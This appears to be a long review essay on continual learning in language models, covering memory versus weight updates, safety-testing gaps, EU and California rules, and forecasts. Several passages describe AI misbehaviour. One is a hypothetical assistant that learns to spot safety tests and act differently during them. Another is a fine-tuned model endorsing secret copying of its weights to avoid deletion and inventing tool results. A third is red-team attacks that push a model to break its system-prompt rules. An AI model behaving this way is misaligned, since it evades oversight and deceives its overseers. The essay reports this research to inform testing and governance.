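Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on a stage from the end of that stage to the end of the final stage, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the average improvement on a stage before the model has trained on it.

Suppose the bookshop's assistant learns to handle refunds, then supplier invoices, then stock counts, with these invented scores:

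| Tested after learning | Refunds | Invoices | Stock counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Refunds | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| Invoices | 60% | 65% | 53% |
| Stock counts | 55% | 60% | 75% |

Backward transfer is ((55 − 70) + (60 − 65))/2 = −10 points, and forward transfer is ((35 − 30) + (53 − 50))/2 = 4 points. The assistant has forgotten some of what it learned about refunds, but it still handles them better than it did at the start. The scores on the current stage matter too, because a model that learned nothing would have a backward transfer of zero, which is better than −10.

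### Four kinds of change

Harrington's team compared eight methods. Two of them improve text and leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites and tests the prompt, and ACE edits the kind of playbook that did poorly in Continual Learning Bench. Four others change the weights, through ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, training on pairs of better and worse answers, or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning, and it measures each attempt's reward against the average for several attempts at the same task. The last two methods compress text, Cartridges into a small added component and In-place TTT into temporary weight changes.

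In the test of changing domains, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised accuracy on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain vanished when the model moved on to biology. ACE also lost its finance gain then. Self-distillation accumulated knowledge more steadily and was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The compression methods mostly stayed flat or got worse.

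GEPA's loss comes partly from carrying a single prompt from one stage to the next. The finance prompt is text, so software could save it and restore it whenever a finance question arrives. The scoring may also exaggerate the forgetting, because each subject required a different answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

Facts that change pose a different problem, because the model has to replace something it learned earlier. Harrington and colleagues compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on 500 changed facts at each of three stages, and also tested it on 50 facts that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation was slow to learn the new facts, partly because its teacher in this experiment was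 the model from the end of the previous stage, which still gave the old answers. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that change the weights, GRPO did best, with an average gain of 1.6 points on changed facts and 6.2 points at its best stage.

These differences are small for tests with 50 questions. Here a score is the share of answers close enough to the right one, and at a score of 0.2 its standard error can be as large as

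√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 points, although using the same questions throughout removes some of the noise. Many of the "changed facts" were also only reformatted or reworded entries. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared. GRPO and the training on pairs of answers then reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, while self-distillation neither learned the changed facts nor harmed the others. GRPO's advantage at updating facts therefore appears in both versions of the test, but it is slight.

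GRPO did much worse when the world drifted gradually and the rewards were noisy. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO lost accuracy on both past and future years. If a price happens to rise, GRPO rewards every attempt that predicted a rise, including those with bad reasons. If one way of reading a report is right 55% of the time and another is right 50% of the time, it would take about 800 reports for each before the expected difference reached two standard errors, and the model had only about 500 reports for each year. With self-distillation, accuracy on future years rose from around 50% before training to about 62%. But each year's test had only 50 reports, and few future years remained by the end, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned anything about shares.

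In the last test, agents carried out chains of tasks in working copies of web applications, with each step depending on what the agent had done before. In a copy of Gmail, the agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%. These results don't show which method works better, because the models differed and only one had a stronger agent to learn from.

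The weight-update methods also had little chance to learn in the other three tests, since each stage allowed only about 16 updates.

### Keeping whole attempts in the context

Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simpler form of text memory than GEPA or ACE. Their agent kept complete records of past attempts in its context, including its actions, what happened and the result, much like the full histories that did well in Continual Learning Bench. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, and worked through 109 tasks in four environments: 22 bugs in a Python library called xarray, 21 file-handling tasks in a simulated set of apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

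The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from them and made more attempts at the same task for practice before moving on. The score therefore measures how much earlier tasks helped with a new one. The researchers ran every method on the same five task orders in each environment:

| Method | xarray | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
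|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Retained context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Retained context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

The retained context in the table held at most one successful attempt per task, and the software stopped adding attempts once the context was full. This was the best of four methods for choosing what to keep. Retained context added 20.6 points to the mean, while GRPO alone added 8.2.

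Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised the result by only 2.2 points. For three of the four context policies, including this one, GRPO improved the result in 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations of environment and task order. A fair coin lands heads at least 13 times in 20 about 13% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence of a benefit. The fourth policy kept both failed and successful attempts until the context was full. GRPO raised its mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved the result in all 20 combinations. That only brought it level with the best context policy alone, so GRPO may have mostly made up for a poorer choice of what to remember.

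The file-handling tasks probably favour retained context. They come from seven templates with three variants each, so a successful attempt at one variant is nearly a worked solution for the next.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Records of the agent's actions help explain the scores. With past attempts in its context, the agent searched the xarray code less often, surveyed the laboratory's rooms less, and almost stopped consulting the documentation in the file apps. It didn't need to rediscover how each environment worked, and even its successful attempts became shorter.

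But the agent also began to skip checks that the new task required. On the financial database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. Retained context raised both the success rate and the number of wrong submissions there, because the agent finished more of its attempts.

Adding GRPO restored much of the checking while keeping the lookups low. In one task, the agent had to read a $119 electricity bill and request a quarter of it from each of three roommates. In a typical failure with retained context alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted at once. That is a quarter of $125, so the agent may have reused a figure from an earlier task. With GRPO added, the agent calculated $119/4 = $29.75 and read the three requests back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for retained context alone.

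GRPO probably has this effect because it rewards the agent for the result of the current task. If an old shortcut fails and a checked attempt succeeds, the next update makes checking more likely. Self-distillation gives a less reliable correction. The teacher model had access to a successful attempt at the same task, so it had less need to investigate, and a student that copies it might learn to skip queries that the student still needs. Mirtaheri and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. They also didn't force the agent to check or prevent it from checking, so we can't tell from their records how much of the improvement came from the checks. Checking doesn't guarantee success. In one database task, the agent trained with GRPO alone ran a query in all 16 attempts and failed every time, apparently because the grader required the rows in an order that the task hadn't specified.

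The researchers also removed either the text memory or the weight adapter from agents that had learned with both. On xarray tasks it had already seen, one such agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the memory. Some of the learning had evidently gone into the weights and remained useful without the text. In the file apps, the adapter alone did worse than the original model, while the memory alone kept most of the benefit.

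### A test in which weight updates won

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found the opposite. In their test, Qwen3-8B had to obey several rules in its system prompt while another model tried to trick it into breaking one. The attacker could send up to three messages, changing its approach after each failure. The defending model met 100 such scenarios once each, in five groups of 20, and the researchers tested it after every group:

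| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Success on all groups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback kept in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| PPO, an older reinforcement learning method | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The final scores include scenarios the model had trained on, so the scores on groups not yet seen are closer to what Mirtaheri and colleagues measured. Self-distillation still scored more than twice as high as feedback in the context.

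**The kind of change** each task required probably explains much of the disagreement. In Mirtaheri's environments, the agent lacked information about a fixed place, such as where some code was or how an app worked, and it could learn this from past attempts. In Fallah's scenarios, the prompt already contained the rules, which differed each time. The model needed to obey them more consistently under pressure, and a record of old attacks doesn't teach that well.

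The feedback in Fallah and colleagues' test was better suited to self-distillation. After each failure, the model received feedback that the user's message was an attack and that its system instructions took priority, a lesson that applied to every scenario. In the other study, the feedback was more often a count of passed tests, which doesn't show a teacher what to do differently. This may be why closely related versions of self-distillation gave the best result in one study and the worst in the other.

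The context was also much weaker in Fallah's test. It held up to 20,000 tokens of old attack messages, verdicts and feedback but omitted the model's own responses, so it contained no examples of a successful defence. Mirtaheri's agent had up to 75,776 tokens of complete attempts in its context.

**The length of the stream** matters because a context fills up, whereas training can continue. On xarray, the policy that kept failures as well as successes had room for attempts at only about three tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried longer streams of 32 and 64 tasks, where GRPO added 6.4 and 4.3 points to the best context policy. They ran each in only one order, so this is weak evidence that weight updates become more valuable over time. Length can't fully explain Fallah's result, since retained context already helped a lot within the 21 or 22 tasks of Mirtaheri's shorter streams.

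Fallah and colleagues also reused each experience in many updates. Self-distillation reached 75.2% when they kept experiences for up to 50 updates, but only 45.3% when they discarded them after one. A fairer test of context would give the model complete successful defences and the larger token allowance. Two of the four researchers work at the company Resolute Labs, and the paper presents its system as a service, so they may have a commercial interest in weight updates.

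GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and Mirtaheri's agent made 32 at each task when it learned this way. An agent can try to fix a software bug 32 times in separate copies of the program, but a bookkeeper won't ask it to make the same refund entry 32 times. Fallah and colleagues therefore left GRPO out and used methods that can learn from a single attempt, which made their test more realistic in this respect.

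### When context is enough

When the software around a model limits its performance, changing that software can help as much as training the model. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on small Qwen models. The software, or harness, controls what enters the context, how the model uses tools and when it stops. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, improving the harness matched the best result from training while using less than 6% as many attempts by the model, not counting the work of the separate system that proposed the changes. The share of attempts that found a document with the answer rose from 27% to 61%.

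On competition mathematics, an untrained model with 2 billion weights got only 0.42% of answers right with its best harness, while training raised accuracy to 15.42%. The untrained model usually failed because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens, as it did in 96% of attempts. Limiting the length of responses and giving it extra chances to state a final answer hardly helped. Training it on its own correct solutions reduced the share of attempts that ran out of tokens to 31%. The weights had to change because the model couldn't follow the harness, but much of what it learned was to finish its answers. After a little training, changes to the harness began to help too, and alternating between training and harness changes raised accuracy to as much as 28.3%.

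In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated between improving prompts with GEPA and training the weights by reinforcement learning, and the results again depended on the task. On a fact-checking task, their version of Qwen3-8B scored 21.2% with the new prompts and new weights, 11.6% with only the new weights, and 10.6% with only the new prompts. In mathematics, almost all of the improvement from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights. However, the mathematics experiment started with a different model that was worse at following instructions, which put the prompts at a disadvantage.

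Text feedback can also help train a model's weights. If every attempt at a task fails, each reward equals the group's average, so methods like GRPO have nothing to reinforce. In an artificial path-finding task, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When GEPA also used comments on failed paths to improve the prompts, the model started to succeed after about 50 steps.

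The combination also worked better when Tiwari and colleagues changed the task every 200 steps. On the second task, predicting the output of computer programs, reinforcement learning alone gained 2.6 points and the combination gained 21.3. Because the prompt contained details of the task, training didn't have to change the model's answers as much. In other experiments, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% smaller than with reinforcement learning alone at the same level of performance. Staying closer to the original model may have preserved the model's ability to learn new tasks.

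These experiments suggest testing whether the model can use the missing information or instruction when it is put into the context. If it can, as it easily can with the bookshop's refund rule, the context is enough until it becomes too full or too expensive. If the model still fails with everything it needs in the context, as the small model did in mathematics, its weights probably have to change. Kim and colleagues recommend a short search for a better harness before any extensive training, since the search costs little and shows what is limiting the system.

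### From 9 billion weights to frontier models

None of these studies changed the weights of a frontier model. Harrington and colleagues and Mirtaheri and colleagues also turned reasoning off. A model that reasons before acting might notice that an old shortcut doesn't fit the new task, which would leave less for GRPO to correct. Frontier models have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning before release.

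Keeping local information in the context probably has a large benefit for frontier models too. They use long contexts better than a 9-billion-weight model does, and several of them improved substantially with their full histories in Continual Learning Bench. The size of the benefit is harder to predict because stronger models may have less to gain, as in Qin and colleagues' tests.

Fallah's result is less likely to hold in its present form for current frontier models. A model that obeys its rules in only 27% of scenarios has much more to learn about following instructions than a frontier model does. But self-distillation may work better in larger models, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests.

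The 2.2 points that GRPO added to the best context policy are the least certain to carry over, since the gain could be chance even with the 9-billion-weight model. Outsiders will find it hard to measure the equivalent gain for a frontier model, because anyone can add text to its context but usually only its developer can change its weights freely.

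## What changing models mean for safety testing and rules

Safety testing also depends on who can change a model's weights. Before release, developers and outside testers check, for example, whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. If the weights then stay fixed, people use the same model that the testers examined.

### What tests of a frozen model can miss

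Strong reasoning is easier to test when a model's weights are fixed. Testers can give the model their hardest problems, repeat a test as often as they like, and let others check the result. They may still underestimate the model, because its performance also depends on the software, tools and computing time that people give it. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on how much of its earlier work the software kept.

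Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers can't try everything that users will try later. They cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable security flaw. Once people know how to build such a system, others can copy it cheaply. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking what an attacker with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, because nobody can be sure of finding the model's absolute limit.

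### How a test result goes out of date

Learning during use adds a different problem. Fazl Barez, the Oxford researcher who commented on Astra's weight edits, describes it in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Testers evaluate a model M and write a report, and the developer then releases M. The report describes the released model only because it is the same model that was tested. If the model updates its weights during use, people are soon using M′ and then M″, but the report still describes M.

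Barez imagines a programming assistant called CodeBot that refuses to write malware when testers ask, then keeps learning after release. It might pick up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them. It might also refuse less often, because most users who object to a refusal are honest programmers. If CodeBot is rewarded for user satisfaction, the reward doesn't discourage it from helping attackers, since they too are satisfied when they get working malware.

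The weights that make a model refuse harmful requests also hold its other abilities, so new training can damage its refusals just as it can make the model forget knowledge. Testing the model again may not solve the problem, because a model that learns from every interaction could also learn from the tests.

The first step is sound, but it shows only that the old report may not apply to the current model. The report could still be accurate if the updates are small or unrelated to safety. The last step can be avoided by turning learning off during each test, as *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues including Barez, proposes. Barez thinks frontier models are still some way from continual learning at scale.

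### Memory and weights compared

Barez excludes external memory from his argument because it doesn't change the weights and people can delete a harmful document. But the first step of his argument also applies to memory, since changing an assistant's stored notes after testing can change its behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat learning in the context, in stored memory and in the weights as three levels of one problem. Popular assistants already have memory, and a test with an empty memory can't show how they will behave after months of use.

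Memory and weights differ more in what people can do when something goes wrong:

| | External memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read the text, but may not foresee its effect | Nobody can read a lesson directly from the numbers |
| Deletion | Delete the entry and any copies or summaries of it | No reliable way to remove one lesson and leave the rest intact |
| Rollback | Restore an earlier copy of the store | Restore earlier weights or remove an adapter |
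| Spread between users | Usually limited to one user or project, unless they share the store | Reaches everyone who uses the updated weights, unless each customer has an adapter |

A developer who has saved a model's earlier weights can restore them exactly, whereas Barez fairly compares deleting a harmful pattern from the current weights to brain surgery. Deciding how far back to go is harder. If the pattern began 300 updates ago, restoring the weights from before then also removes 300 updates of useful learning, unless the developer kept the data and can train again without the harmful part. Testing whether the model still repeats a harmful lesson isn't enough to show that the lesson is gone, since O'Neill and colleagues found traces of facts that their model could no longer use.

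Memory is also harder to clean up than the table may suggest, because users can't always see everything an assistant has stored, and a harmful note can outlast the chat it came from and the model that wrote it.

### Side effects of updates

In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples could make it refuse fewer harmful requests. This can be explained as ordinary forgetting, since harmless examples give the model no practice at refusing. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that update themselves, lists the loss of safety from apparently harmless training as a known risk of changing weights. It also notes that agents built on frontier models often update their memory and skills instead, because their builders can't change the weights.

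Safety lost through self-training can be hard to restore. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 paper, reports that a model with 7 billion weights behaved safely in 59.5% of cases after training itself further. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers raised this only to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. More extensive fine-tuning might have worked better, but it would have needed more human supervision, which self-training is partly meant to avoid.

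*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 learning steps and found that they became less safe even when their experience was harmless. Giving them examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made them refuse too many acceptable requests. A developer who measured only harmful answers would count this as a success, so tests after an update also need to include harmless requests.

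New facts can change a model's behaviour without any training on how to behave. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, Juggins (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents of about 1,000 tokens each. The documents described a fictional research group that concluded in 2027 that advanced AI agents were moral persons. Juggins then asked the model 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user's bitcoin wallet after complaining of degrading, unpaid work. The share of answers that sympathised with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. Putting a summary of the invented findings in the original model's prompt had an even larger effect, so a saved note might do the same.

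The 38% figure is rough because the 50 questions were ten questions about one story, each in five versions. Juggins also ran longer tests in which another model questioned the trained model in seven scenarios, five times each. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion, though it rejected disabling a shutdown. It behaved much like the original model in five workplace scenarios. In the remaining scenario, it invented the results of tool requests, which made the comparison unreliable.

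The new belief had little effect on most of the workplace tests, which is reassuring. But the trained model often seemed to use what it had learned only when given a cue, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". A general safety test without those cues could miss the change, so testers would need to know what the model had learned since its last test and write some of their questions accordingly.

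### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and including later development by the original provider. The provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life, so repeated small updates don't end the duty.

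Treating all versions as one model could also let providers delay compliance. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) suggests that providers could argue that an old model keeps this deadline even after they modify it. Earlier drafts of the guidelines would have applied a separate computing threshold to the original provider's changes too.

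That threshold now applies only when someone else modifies the model. The modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if its training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

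Juggins's experiment shows how much a modifier can do below that level. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training. With 32 billion weights and about 23 million tokens, counting repeats, that gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about 7,500 times less than a third of 10²³. A bookshop that fine-tuned a downloaded model on its own corrections would use far less still and would almost certainly not become a provider. That seems sensible for a bookshop, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines since August 2026.

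The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals more directly with later changes. Companies can follow it to show that they comply, and developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at set points, which they may define by time, training computation or user access. If a deliberate change materially undermines their earlier safety case, they must complete a full reassessment before releasing the change. They must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Under the Code, further training, new tools and more computation per answer are all possible reasons for an update.

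It is unclear whether changes count as "deliberate" when a model updates itself. The developer deliberately turns on the learning but may not know what any one update will change. For changes that aren't deliberate, the Code allows a reasonable time after the developer becomes aware of the problem, and people may already be using the changed model by then.

California's SB 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires these companies to explain how they decide what qualifies. A company could compare each version only with the previous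 one, so many small changes might never require a new report.

An October 2026 column in the Indian business newspaper Mint argues that computing thresholds will miss small models that become very capable by learning after deployment. Its main evidence is SEAL's success on puzzles. But SEAL started over on each puzzle, so the result doesn't show that small models can keep accumulating abilities.

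The column proposes making whoever deploys a learning model strictly liable for harm, comparing the developer to an electricity company whose responsibility ends at the household meter. Strict liability would encourage caution, but the analogy is imperfect because the developer designs the procedure that turns a customer's experience into changes in the weights. A customer such as a hospital may have no way to check that procedure, so the developer should probably keep some responsibility.

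### Tests, limits and rollback

Repeated testing can be practical if everyone uses the same model. Suppose an update raises the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 2,300 answers from each version. If a million customers each had their own adapter, the same check would need 2.3 billion answers per round. Testers should also compare each version with the one they originally approved, because ten updates that each add 0.1 percentage points would double the rate from 1% to 2%, but this test couldn't reliably detect any one of them.

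Barez also suggests a limit on how far the model may drift before testers must examine it again. KL divergence is an obvious measure of drift, but its average over ordinary requests can hide a serious change. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and an update reduces the model's chance of refusing it from 99% to 1%. The divergence on that request is about 4.5, but the average over all requests is only 0.00045. If the update instead changed the model's choice between two greetings from 50–50 to 60–40 in every conversation, the average would be about 0.02, roughly 45 times as large. Testers therefore need to measure drift on dangerous requests separately.

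Another proposal is to freeze the parts of the model that handle safety and let only other parts learn. This should reduce accidental damage, but it can't guarantee that behaviour stays the same. For example, a LoRA adapter leaves every original weight frozen and can still change whether the model refuses. Tighter limits also restrict useful learning. Barez hopes researchers will eventually be able to check after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still there, but current methods mostly describe models that don't change.

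Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test every update for every user. They propose simulating many long histories of use before release, measuring behaviour during each one, and training a monitor to predict when a deployed system is likely to start behaving badly. The developer could then pause learning or restore an earlier version.

Such simulations may miss rare failures. If none of 300 simulated users causes a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or 10,000 users in a million. This estimate also assumes that real users resemble the simulated ones, and attackers will try to behave differently. Small differences in experience may also grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't yet know how often this happens in AI systems that learn, and recommend studying today's memory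 systems first.

### Updates as ordinary new versions

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting experience first and changing the weights later, as Cursor does with Composer. Each version is frozen while people use it, so testers can examine the same weights that users will get. The developer can also keep old versions and return to one if something goes wrong. On this view, continual learning needs faster testing but no new theory of safety, and the EU Code's reassessment before a material change already fits this approach fairly well.

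This case is convincing for one model that many people share, if the developer waits for the safety tests. But if a thorough expert assessment took two weeks and Composer kept its five-hour cycle, Cursor would produce about 67 newer versions before the assessment ended. Cursor would have to update Composer less often, or rely on quick automatic tests for most updates and save the experts for larger changes. Automatic tests can miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

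Staged versions help less when every customer has a separate adapter, because the number of versions grows with the number of customers. They also don't control what an assistant writes to its memory between releases. The bookshop would have to wait for its refund correction to pass the tests, and until then its assistant would probably rely on a saved note.

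## How forecasts use the distinction

Much of the disagreement about how soon AI will do most office work is about how well saved notes can substitute for learning on the job. Models with frozen weights could soon do a large share of this work if most tasks need only good reasoning about a prompt and some documents. But if most tasks depend on what people pick up over months in a job, broad automation may not come until models can learn as they work.

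### Patel's case for delay

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the lack of continual learning is the main thing holding AI back at work. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and said that, unlike his human editors, they didn't improve with practice. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then write advice for the next beginner. No beginner would play well at the first attempt, however good the advice became.

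Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his audience as well as a human editor would. Most of the information needed for the taxes is in documents or available by asking, so the four-year gap roughly reflects how much harder he thought learning on the job would be. He also estimated that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

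In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that a human-level version could take another 5 to 10 years. That would be about 2030 to 2035, which fits his earlier date. He also described a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answered that one laboratory's slides don't justify a training run, and that most jobs consist of many small tasks like this, which differ between workplaces and from day to day.

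By June 2026, Patel had made a further argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Models had improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and apps than at programming, although a program can check the result in both cases. He thought this was partly because practice on websites and apps is harder to repeat. A thousand agents can attempt the same bug in identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company, so a model would have to learn such work from very few examples.

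Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in 2025 that learning on the job matters, but thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples, which resembles an efficient form of reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought other weaknesses held models back more on most useful tasks, since programming agents couldn't yet match a person given three hours. Models have since easily exceeded that level in METR's tests, so missing local knowledge probably explains a larger share of the remaining failures.

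*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, includes other replies. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expected the limit to hold until someone finds a trick that removes it, as reinforcement learning on chains of thought did for reasoning. Mowshowitz thought Patel had given up on text too early, because a model might learn much of Patel's style from a set of his own rewritten paragraphs in its context.

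The saxophone comparison is convincing for skills that people can't put into words, but not for something like the bookshop's refund rule. The experiments comparing context with weights found examples of both kinds. Records of past attempts helped Mirtaheri's agent a great deal, while records of old attacks didn't help the model that Fallah and colleagues tested. Patel's forecast depends on how much office work requires skills that people can't put into words, which nobody has measured.

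### Whether context and retraining are enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic. In August 2025 he said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", as Transformer reported. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that broad training combined with in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, and would at least get most of the way there. He said that a million words would take him days or weeks to read, while a model can take in a context of similar length at once. A new engineer might need six months to get to know a large program, but Claude Code can read it. He added that users seldom complained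 about the model's lack of experience at their company. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two, perhaps partly through longer contexts.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code already serves as an external memory. This seems right, since few other jobs leave such a complete written record.

Longer contexts would help only if someone recorded the experience, and they would have to be much longer. If an employee hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day, six months (125 working days) comes to 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens. The key-value cache for those tokens would take about 3 terabytes in the illustrative model used earlier. A video editor's experience would need far more, because video uses many tokens. Compression would reduce these figures but lose some detail.

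Patel has also argued that the companies' spending is evidence against an early solution. They pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use browsers, spreadsheets and office software. He reasons that this would be a waste if models were about to learn such things on the job. Amodei answered that the aim is to help models generalise, not to cover every skill. Early language models generalised poorly when developers trained them on a narrow range of text and much better when they trained them on a broad range, and he expects the same of reinforcement learning. A company might also want models to know Excel from the first day, however well they learn later, so the spending is fairly weak evidence for either side.

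Some writers think continual learning needs no special solution. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, according to Transformer. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make a modest form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, partly because newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes. Models can still bring up irrelevant notes, however. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes Claude ending an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

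### Proposals for a different design

Sutton and Javed reject the plan to scale up current models. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton estimated that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed want to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns continuously from its own experience and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Their argument from the big world hypothesis supports constant adjustment, but it doesn't show that the adjustment has to happen in the weights.

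Sutton also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units. Experiments by Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, are good evidence that the method prevents loss of plasticity in fairly small networks. Forgetting is a different problem, so Sutton's claim needs separate evidence, preferably from a large language model.

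*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, starts from how children learn. It proposes combining two kinds of learning under a controller:

| Part | What it does | Weakness on its own |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Learns by observing and predicting, as language models do in pre-training | Can't tell causes from correlations |
| System B | Learns by acting and seeing what happens | Needs a great many attempts |
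| System M | Decides what to attend to, and when to observe, explore or practise | Has nothing to control without the other two |

Engineers now do most of the work of the controller, System M, by choosing training data and deciding when to retrain. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) explains that System M would respond to signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and would stay fixed during an agent's life while Systems A and B kept learning. A process modelled on evolution would improve System M over millions of simulated lives, favouring agents that learn quickly in unfamiliar surroundings.

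The proposal by Dupoux and colleagues resembles Amodei's view in that a long outer process builds a system that then learns quickly by a fixed procedure. Amodei compares pre-training to something between evolution and a person's own learning. In his first route, the context changes during the agent's life, whereas Dupoux and colleagues would have the learned parts of the network change. Their proposal would need very fast and realistic simulators, including of social life, and enough computation to simulate all the agents' lives. It is a research programme and gives no date. Sutton's and Javed's target also can't yet be used to judge their accuracy as forecasters.

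### An illustration with 100 tasks

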